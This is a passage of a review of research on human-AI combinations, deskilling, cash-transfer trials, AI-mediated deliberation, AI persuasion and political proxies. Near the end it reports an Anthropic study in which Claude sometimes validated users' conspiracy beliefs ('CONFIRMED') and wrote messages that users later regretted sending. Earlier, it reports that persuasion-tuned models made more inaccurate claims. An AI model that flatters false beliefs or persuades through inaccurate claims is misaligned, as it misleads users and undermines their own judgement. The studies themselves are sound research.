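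*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses both results. It uses *human augmentation* for cases where people with AI beat people alone, and *synergy* for cases where they beat both people alone and AI alone. Augmentation is the weaker test, because people can pass it by copying a better machine most of the time. Removing the people would lower accuracy from 90% to 73% in the bird task but raise it from 69% to 73% in the hotel task, so they would have no leverage in the hotel task.

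In both tasks, people had to judge when to trust the AI. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the person and the AI would both be wrong about the same bird 5% of the time (0.19 × 0.27), and someone who always knew which to believe would be right 95% of the time. The same calculation for hotel reviews gives 88%. People came fairly close to this limit with the birds but fell far short of it with the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at deciding when to overrule it.

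They found the same pattern across 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To average results measured in errors, minutes or grades, they used Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. On average, people with AI beat people alone by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

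Where people were stronger than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but where the AI was stronger, the combination underperformed the AI alone by 0.54. If this holds for later systems, people will add less as AI improves, because the AI will be stronger on more tasks.

The loss may partly reflect how the experimenters divided the work. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Most results also came from tasks with a fixed set of options, where the combination lost 0.27. In open-ended tasks such as writing, it gained 0.19, though this could be due to chance.

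### What newer models changed

Most of the AI systems in those experiments could classify things but not write. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the most unusual experiments. The estimate is too uncertain to show that this gap has widened since the earlier analysis, but there is no sign that better models have closed it.

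AI agents did most of the work for the new analysis, including finding the papers and extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second agent, running on another company's model, reviewed a sample and agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people working alone, so the estimate of 0.53 may be too high.

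Results were better in experiments where people and AI did different parts of the work. This fits the suspicion about the older experiments, but the experiments that split the work may also have differed in other ways.

People may also need time to learn when an AI system is wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that most experiments overlooked features that help people learn, such as telling them whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better when participants got this feedback, though the evidence is tentative. The AI's explanations were associated with gains when participants also received feedback, and with losses when they did not. A clerk who sees every month which of the AI's invoices were rejected could therefore become more useful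 than a participant in a twenty-minute experiment.

### Tools that automate and tools that collaborate

In The Atlantic, David Autor and James Manyika, who works at Google, blame many disappointing results on the design of the tools. An automation tool, such as an automatic gearbox, does a job without requiring expertise from its user. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, is useful only to someone who knows what to do with it. They argue that a tool designed to automate a whole task also works badly as a collaboration tool when the automation fails.

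CheXpert, an AI system for reading X-rays, outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists in an experiment, yet the radiologists were no more accurate on average when they could see its predictions. They often overruled confident predictions and followed uncertain ones. CheXpert could not use a patient's medical history or discuss a disagreement, so a radiologist could only accept its estimate or ignore it.

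By contrast, in a study of 2,133 medical cases, doctors who reviewed AI suggestions before giving an answer were right on roughly 85% more cases than doctors alone, and on 15 to 20% more than AI alone. The doctors and the AI tended to miss different things. Autor and Manyika conclude that good design can help people and AI do better together than either does alone, though they expect AI to take over some diagnosis completely. The combination can do better only while people still know or notice something that the AI does not.

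In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at the consumer goods firm Procter & Gamble spend a day developing ideas for real products. They randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs of one technical and one commercial specialist, with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Expert judges scored the ideas. Compared with individuals without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

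Goldfarb relied on this result when he argued that AI could give one person the abilities of a whole department. AI did broaden the range of ideas that individuals proposed. Without it, technical specialists mostly proposed technical ideas and commercial specialists commercial ones, but with it both proposed a mixture. Adding a second person raised the average score by 0.24 without AI but by only 0.02 with it, so on this measure AI complemented the individual and substituted for the colleague. Pairs with AI were still more likely to produce the very best ideas. The experiment did not test AI working alone, so it cannot show whether even one person was necessary.

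People can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, in which experienced programmers worked on their own large projects. They took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. The AI lacked their tacit knowledge of each project, such as which old features a change must not break. Coding tools have improved greatly since, so the delay may have disappeared, but a firm that asks its staff whether AI helps may still get the wrong answer.

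### Whether people can still do without AI

People who work well with AI may not be able to check its work, reject its advice or take over when it fails. Autor and Manyika give the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Its airspeed sensors froze over the Atlantic and the autopilot switched off. The pilots had little recent practice at flying by hand, and they stalled an aircraft they could have kept in the air. A town whose planners had not drawn up a plan themselves for ten years might be in a similar position if it cancelled its AI contract.

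*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports the best-known trial of this kind. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the details. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school took part. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, pupils practised it, and then they sat an exam without help. Some classes practised with books and notes. Others used GPT Base, which was much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints.

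| Average score out of 100 | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with the help shown | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

GPT Base improved pupils' practice scores by 48% but lowered their exam scores by 17%. When the researchers sent it the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only about half the time. But its reasoning errors had little measurable effect on exam scores, so Bastani and colleagues think pupils learned less mainly because they asked for solutions instead of working them out. Pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

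In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a similar loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (0.74 standard deviations). They had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check an AI system's work. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

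### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people also try less hard after using AI. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. Some participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems, then lost access without warning. Everyone then faced three more problems, which they could skip.

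| Task | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but in the AI group even people who could not do fractions could pass by copying answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a test before the AI appeared, and the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

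Participants also had little reason to persist because their pay did not depend on correct answers, and they may simply have been annoyed at losing the assistant. Someone whose job was at stake might try harder. Liu and colleagues tested people only minutes after removing the AI, so they do not know whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with years of use.

### A trial in which AI helped people learn

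Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken immediately afterwards without it than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, and they wrote better essays without help.

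The tasks probably explain much of the difference. GPT Base could solve the problems the Turkish pupils needed to practise on, whereas the undergraduates needed to understand a subject, which AI could explain to them. They also spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching for information.

Contractor and Reyes also held study time roughly constant. Outside an experiment, students who finish sooner can stop studying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed students on a commercial mathematics platform for almost three years after ChatGPT appeared, and concludes that generative AI reduced both the time they spent on problems and what they learned from them. The students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so this is weaker evidence of causation than a trial would provide, but it covers millions of interactions in ordinary use. Both findings can be true if AI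 can help people learn more per hour but also lead them to study for fewer hours.

Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. But experts can also lose skills. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues found that the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors detected growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the clinics introduced an AI detector. The study was not randomised, and the patients or the workload may also have changed.

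### Designs that prevented the loss

GPT Tutor provides the strongest evidence that design can protect learning, because researchers randomly assigned classes to use it. Teachers supplied the solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, and the model was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. This prevented almost all of the harm, but pupils did no better than those who had used books. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, 2025) reports a trial in four high-school classes that tested GPT-4 sessions as a replacement for ordinary homework. The pupils who used GPT-4 learned at least as much as the others, and one group learned significantly more.

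In other trials, people protected their skills by the way they used an ordinary assistant. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without AI. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the four who let the AI write everything averaged 39% in the quiz, while the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two others, who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, averaged 86%.

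These people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start. The groups in Liu and colleagues' study did equally well in a test beforehand, which makes a difference in ability less likely, but they may still have differed in curiosity.

In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. A tool that made people attempt a problem before it helped might therefore preserve some practice. But at home, a pupil who finds the tutor's hints tiresome can get the answer from another chatbot. The Turkish school had staff in the room to stop pupils from opening other websites.

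A tool can also let people practise their skills as they work. A head-up display shows pilots their speed and flight path on a transparent screen in front of them while they fly the aircraft. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have found that pilots using the display damage fewer tails and tyres on landing than automatic landing systems do. The pilots also stay in practice in case the display fails.

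Not every lost skill reduces a person's agency. Most people who drive automatic cars lose nothing important by being unable to use a clutch. The most important skills to keep are those people need to judge an AI system's work or to run things without it. Organisations cannot tell from AI-assisted work who still has these skills. Yao (2026) makes this point in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, using records of 10,419 competitive programmers. Some seem to have used AI to practise and others to avoid practising, but both groups can submit the same answers online. Contests that ban AI and watch entrants in person appear to select those who practised.

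### What people do with a guaranteed income

Keynes doubted that people would know what to do with freedom from economic worry. Several trials have given people enough money to need wages less, though no experiment has removed that need entirely.

OpenResearch, a non-profit organisation that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran one of the largest cash experiments in the United States. From late 2020 it paid 1,000 people on low incomes in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, to spend as they liked. It paid another 2,000 people, chosen at random from the same pool, $50 a month.

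In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, or about 70 hours a year. Recipients were also two percentage points less likely to be in the labour market, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. Excluding the payments, recipients' income was about $1,500 a year lower, a reduction of about one dollar for every eight they received. In a later version of the paper, the estimated reductions are larger, at about $2,000 a year in income and 3.9 percentage points in labour market participation.

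Recipients spent more of the freed time on leisure than on anything else. They did not move into better jobs, and on average they did not invest significantly more in education or training, although younger recipients may have. They took more interest in starting a business, and more of them said they intended to, but the number who did so within three years did not clearly increase.

Vivalt and colleagues conclude that other productive activities did not make up for the lost work. That is a fair economic judgement, but it does not settle whether recipients gained personal agency. If the accounts clerk had been in the trial, a survey of her time would have counted as leisure both an afternoon restoring her boat and an afternoon scrolling through videos because she was too tired for anything else. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask people what they had set out to do and whether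 they had managed it.

Other results from the trial are also modest. Miller and colleagues found that recipients felt less stressed in the first year, but that the improvement had faded by the second. Broockman and colleagues found little effect on political views or participation. This is some evidence against the hope that people with more money and time will use them to gain collective influence. But the recipients were scattered among neighbours who had received nothing, and they had no shared cause to organise around.

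A German trial paid about 120 people €1,200 a month for three years, and they did not work significantly less than a comparison group. The two trials do not necessarily conflict, because a trial with so few recipients could easily miss a fall in working time of an hour a week.

The trials show only how people respond to a temporary extra income. They do not show that people would keep working if they no longer had to, because a thousand dollars a month does not replace a wage and recipients knew the payments would stop. Someone who resigned in 2021 would have needed another job by the end of 2023.

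### From a trial to a whole society

Researchers often publish results after the AI they tested has gone out of date. Shen and Tamkin used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, as did Contractor and Reyes. Bastani and colleagues used an even older model. A more capable model can explain a subject better but can also do more of a person's work, and the old results do not show which effect will grow faster. The assistants in these trials also responded only when prompted. Shen and Tamkin think people would probably learn even less with AI agents, because users would not have to work out what to ask.

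Everyone in these experiments also lived among people who had learned their skills without AI. If one trainee at the depot copies every route from an AI system, an older colleague can correct her. If all trainees do so for thirty years, no colleague will be left who can correct them. Skills could also hold up better than the trials suggest, if schools replaced homework with supervised exams and employers paid for practice without AI. A trial that changes the tools for a few hundred people but leaves schools and employers as they are cannot predict either result.

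*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a gap in the evidence. Experimenters can measure whether people are gaining a skill, but only in small groups. AI companies can observe millions of users, but their records show how people use the skills they have, not whether they are learning new ones. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. To find out, someone would have to test many ordinary users without AI, repeatedly, for years.

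Cash can also have different effects when everyone receives it. Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund, often between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with a combination of similar states in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They found no fall in the share of Alaskans with a job, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Employment may have held up because residents spent the money locally and so created work for one another. A trial with a thousand recipients in two large states would miss this effect, along with any rise in rents if every tenant had another $1,000 a month.

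Neither Alaska's dividend nor the OpenResearch payments can show whether people who lived on a state income would keep quiet for fear of losing it. Alaska's dividend is small, and the state still needs its residents' work. The OpenResearch recipients were promised three years of payments regardless of how they voted, and most of them could still earn a wage.

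## Experiments on groups: deliberation and persuasion

Residents who want to change the plan for their town first have to agree on what they want instead. A public meeting about the footbridge might attract sixty people, and a few would do most of the talking. AI could help thousands of residents find a position they share. The company that runs the plan could also use AI to talk residents out of that position in individual conversations. Researchers have tested both uses in large experiments.

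### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built an AI mediator at Google DeepMind. They called it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Groups of about five British adults used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about fifteen minutes:

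1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many group statements that try to combine the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system treats these predictions as votes in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the drafts that do best.
4. The members rank those drafts themselves, and their votes decide the winner.
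5. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The system drafts revised statements, the members rank them, and everyone then chooses between the best original and the best revision.

The result depends on how the system counts the votes, so whoever chooses the counting rule can change the group's statement without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose draft A would keep the town's footbridge, draft B would open it only in school hours, and draft C would close it. Three of five residents rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them C, B, A. In this kind of ranked-choice election, A wins because a majority prefers it to each alternative. Under a rule based only on the least satisfied member's ranking, B wins because nobody ranks it last. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that researchers tried a rule of this second type in an earlier system.

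### Whether it helped people agree

The experiments involved 5,734 people. Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one randomly chosen member of each group mediating. They trained these mediators and offered them a bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

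The human mediators were not professionals, and their groups did not get a round of critiques, so the result does not show that AI is better than a skilled mediator. The AI's speed may matter more, since it wrote a statement in seconds and people needed several minutes. A council might be able to run a thousand groups with AI, even if it could never pay for that many human mediators.

Critiques improved the statements. Members preferred the revised version about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, they also ranked revisions based on their critiques above revisions made without using the critiques, so they weren't simply favouring the later version.

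Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of a group on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other. A group of five scores 20 if it splits three to two and 60 if it splits four to one. Scores rose by about eight points on average, as if one person had joined the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%. Scores did not change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions, but they did rise when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. This suggests that the mediation mattered more than the AI.

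In groups that disagreed, people in the minority made up 29% of members. By Tessler and colleagues' measure, their opinions had a weight of 29% in the machine's first statements and 36% in its revised ones. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no experts, and the machine cannot check facts, so a misinformed group could agree on an inaccurate statement.

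Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views by talking to one another. Tessler and colleagues reply that members can endorse a statement that records their disagreement fairly. But members never talk to one another in this procedure, so they may agree on a statement without getting to know anyone who disagrees with them.

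### Later tests and public uses

No independent team appears to have repeated the whole experiment. Later studies have tested AI that joins a live discussion, with mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people in groups of three chose between candidates after discussing what each member knew. A language model that addressed the whole group was best at bringing out facts that favoured the right candidate. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups divided money between charities, and members felt about as satisfied and as heard with an AI facilitator as without one.

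*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people, especially those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would run it. An assembly without the sceptics would agree more easily but represent the public less well.

Public bodies mostly use AI for simpler jobs. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026) examines 50 cases from 22 countries. The most widespread tools summarise comments, answer questions or translate, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Policy brief analyses 50 global AI citizen participation initiatives* (2026). In Cambridge, one such tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written consultation responses. In Finland, over 18,000 people took part in a consultation through Polis, a platform that lets participants vote on one another's statements and groups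 participants by how they voted.

The London borough of Camden is trying a process closer to an assembly, which the think tank Demos describes in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. More than 1,200 residents said what would matter most to them if they needed social care. A randomly selected group of 41 then discussed the subject in three online sessions, using different software from the Habermas Machine. The wider public comments on their ideas before the group reaches its conclusions.

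### What makes AI persuasive

The Habermas Machine is designed to find a statement that a group will accept, but a campaign or company can instead tell a model which position to argue for. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models persuade people when used this way, in a study of 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

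Models told only to be as persuasive as possible raised agreement by 8.3 points relative to the control group. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it by 10.6 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average. Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

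The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. Yet a model they told to make up information was no more persuasive. The errors therefore seem to be a side effect of making so many claims, and a developer might be able to reduce them without losing much persuasive power.

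### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June and later revised, compared newer models with people. Participants typed messages to a partner for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

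| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not clearly improve their results.

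The AI's advantage came largely from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The written format therefore suited the AI, and the result may not carry over to conversations on a doorstep or at a public meeting.

AI also persuaded people to donate more money. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6p, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

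Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

### Who could steer whom

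If one resident in twenty discussed the footbridge with the company's AI, and those residents' support for closing it rose by 13 points, average support across the town would rise by about 0.65 points. Some months later, only about a tenth of a point might remain. Few people would volunteer for such a conversation without pay. But many people now talk to an AI assistant every week, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

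Persuasive AI could also help people with little power. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small open model, which anyone can download, to be at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The parents who want to keep the footbridge could probably afford something similar. If both sides had equally good AI, their efforts might partly cancel out.

AI suppliers would still have an advantage, because they can decide which positions their models argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could concentrate influence even if everyone had equal access. Users might not notice, since participants were barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when a larger share of its claims was inaccurate.

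A mediator could steer people too. Tessler and colleagues looked for signs that slanted statements had caused the shifts in opinion and found none, but they tested their own system, which was meant to mediate fairly. If the planning company ran the mediator, it could ask residents which route should replace the footbridge, a form of what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control. To guard against this, residents would need to control the questions and the counting rule, and outsiders would need to be able to inspect the model.

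### AI proxies that vote or lobby

Even with a fast mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) treats this limit on human attention as a reason to let AI representatives deliberate for people. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders explore a more ambitious version in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. An AI system would learn someone's political views from their past votes and conversations, and ask when it was unsure. At first it might advise them how to vote or where to donate. Later it might vote for them on hundreds of questions a year, or sit in a legislature where millions of proxies debate and pass laws. Unlike the agents Krier proposes for bargaining over noise and traffic, these proxies would make rules that bind everyone.

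Someone with two jobs and small children has little time for meetings, so a proxy might give her more say than she has now. Schneier and Sanders also hope proxies would help minorities whom electoral districts leave unrepresented.

An AI proxy's effect on its owner's agency depends on how faithfully it represents the owner. No one appears to have tested this with proxies that cast binding votes. The closest test is *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), in which Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo trained models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals. The models predicted people's other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone agreed with their preferred candidate on everything, but that rule is easy to beat. The Habermas Machine's predicted rankings also helped it find statements people liked, but each person had just written an opinion on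 the same question, whereas a proxy would have to guess its owner's views on new questions.

Errors matter most when they fall on one side. Suppose 52% of voters want to keep the footbridge. If one proxy in ten votes the wrong way at random, the bridge still gets 51.6% of the vote. If only the supporters' proxies make errors, at the same rate, it gets 46.8% and loses. This could happen if supporters express themselves in ways that the model interprets less accurately. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who use non-standard English.

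Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) argue in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* that people cannot outsource setting the agenda, forming a common will or making the final choice without undermining what makes these worthwhile. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate proxy. In the town, residents set the agenda when they decide that the footbridge needs a vote. They form a common will when they argue about it and some change their minds. They make the final choice when they vote and accept responsibility for the result.

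The Habermas Machine experiments give some support to the point about forming a common will. Participants said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30% of discussions. A proxy that kept to a person's original opinion would misrepresent her in those cases. If it changed its position during a debate with other proxies, it would be revising her opinion without her taking part.

Voters already leave most of this work to politicians, which a defender of proxies can cite, but politicians argue in public, and voters can question them and vote them out. Lazar and Cuéllar's objection is also weaker for routine matters. A resident who has always wanted later buses loses little if a proxy repeats the request. The objection is strongest where people have not yet made up their minds, and a proxy may not be able to recognise those cases. Schneier and Sanders share part of the worry, warning in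 AI Frontiers that people could lose the ability to govern themselves if proxies did it for them. Lazar and Cuéllar would still welcome AI agents that detect manipulation or help people organise against a company or government.

### Agreement without influence

No official had to act on what Tessler and colleagues' assembly decided. Officials are often free to ignore real assemblies too. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes how 29 randomly selected residents of an American county spent three weekends debating how their government should use AI. They made 35 recommendations, which councillors say they will consider. In 2020, a French assembly of 150 citizens made 149 proposals on climate change. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government dropped some and weakened others.

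The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* cites a 2023 survey in which fewer than one in three people thought their government would adopt the opinion expressed in a public consultation. If AI made consultations cheaper, governments could hold many more of them without acting on any of the results.

Taiwan's experience shows that officials sometimes listen. In 2015, a public consultation called vTaiwan used Polis to ask people how the government should regulate Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. Participants agreed on points such as insurance and fair competition. The following year, the government created a new category of taxi that could take bookings through an app and did not have to be yellow. Ministers were not bound by the consultation, and taxi drivers were also protesting, so it is hard to say how much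 of the change the consultation caused.

Agreement can still help people use the leverage they have. Each of the town's van drivers may be afraid to strike alone, and a mediator could help them find demands they would all support. But agreement would not restore the leverage they lost when self-driving vans took over most deliveries.

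## How people use deployed AI, and what they say they want

In experiments, researchers choose the task and usually decide what the AI may do, whereas in ordinary use people decide what to hand over to it. AI companies keep the records of people's conversations with their assistants, so outsiders depend largely on what the companies publish. Anthropic has published several studies of how people use its assistant, Claude.

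### Beliefs, values and actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025 for signs that the assistant might disempower people. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not match their values.

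Suppose a parent in the town asks an AI assistant for help with a letter about the footbridge. The assistant could disempower her in different ways. It might tell her, wrongly, that hardly any children use the bridge. It might press her to accept that lower taxes matter more than a safe walk to school, which she does not believe. Or it might draft a letter that asks only for a new road sign, and she might send it unread because she is busy.

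The definition leaves out a lot. People who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill, but Sharma and colleagues would not count them as disempowered. Patients who defer to a doctor are not disempowered either, if the doctor's advice serves their values. People can also count as empowered if they see their situation clearly and act on their values but fail to change anything, like the councillors who voted unsuccessfully to keep the footbridge.

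A transcript seldom shows what somebody truly values. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked mainly for *disempowerment potential*, meaning a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. AI models did most of the sorting:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users showed malicious intent.
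2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. It also rated four conditions that might raise the risk: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.
3. Models then described the behaviour in the flagged conversations, grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group, so that the researchers could study patterns without exposing individual users.

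### How common the severe cases were

The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which the classifier found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe risks to value judgements and to actions were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs.

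Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture. They made up less than 1% of conversations about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

In some of the worst conversations, Claude told users they were right to believe in an organised conspiracy against them, using words such as "CONFIRMED". It endorsed what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods. In other such conversations, it wrote romantic messages in full and told users when to send them, and users came back to ask what to say next. Users mostly asked for this kind of help and seldom resisted it.

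Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or filed documents because of it. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying "it wasn't me". These figures probably miss many cases, because people who regret a message may never tell the assistant, and people who still hold a distorted belief won't express regret about it.

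The classifier could also have made the problem look more common than it is. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that measure counts a rating of "severe" as agreement even when a person would have chosen "moderate". Even a small error rate can distort the count when severe cases are rare. Suppose 500 of a million conversations are truly severe, and the classifier finds them all but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the others. It would report about 1,000 severe cases, and about half would be mistakes. The first model, however, discarded a little over 10% of the conversations it should have kept, which would make the problem look less common. Sharma and colleagues accept that their method gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

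Sharma and colleagues' data also come from one company, which used its own model to rate conversations with its own assistant. Other assistants behave differently and attract different users. The team has published its classifier instructions, so a rival company could repeat the analysis on its own records.

### Change over time, and what users liked

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

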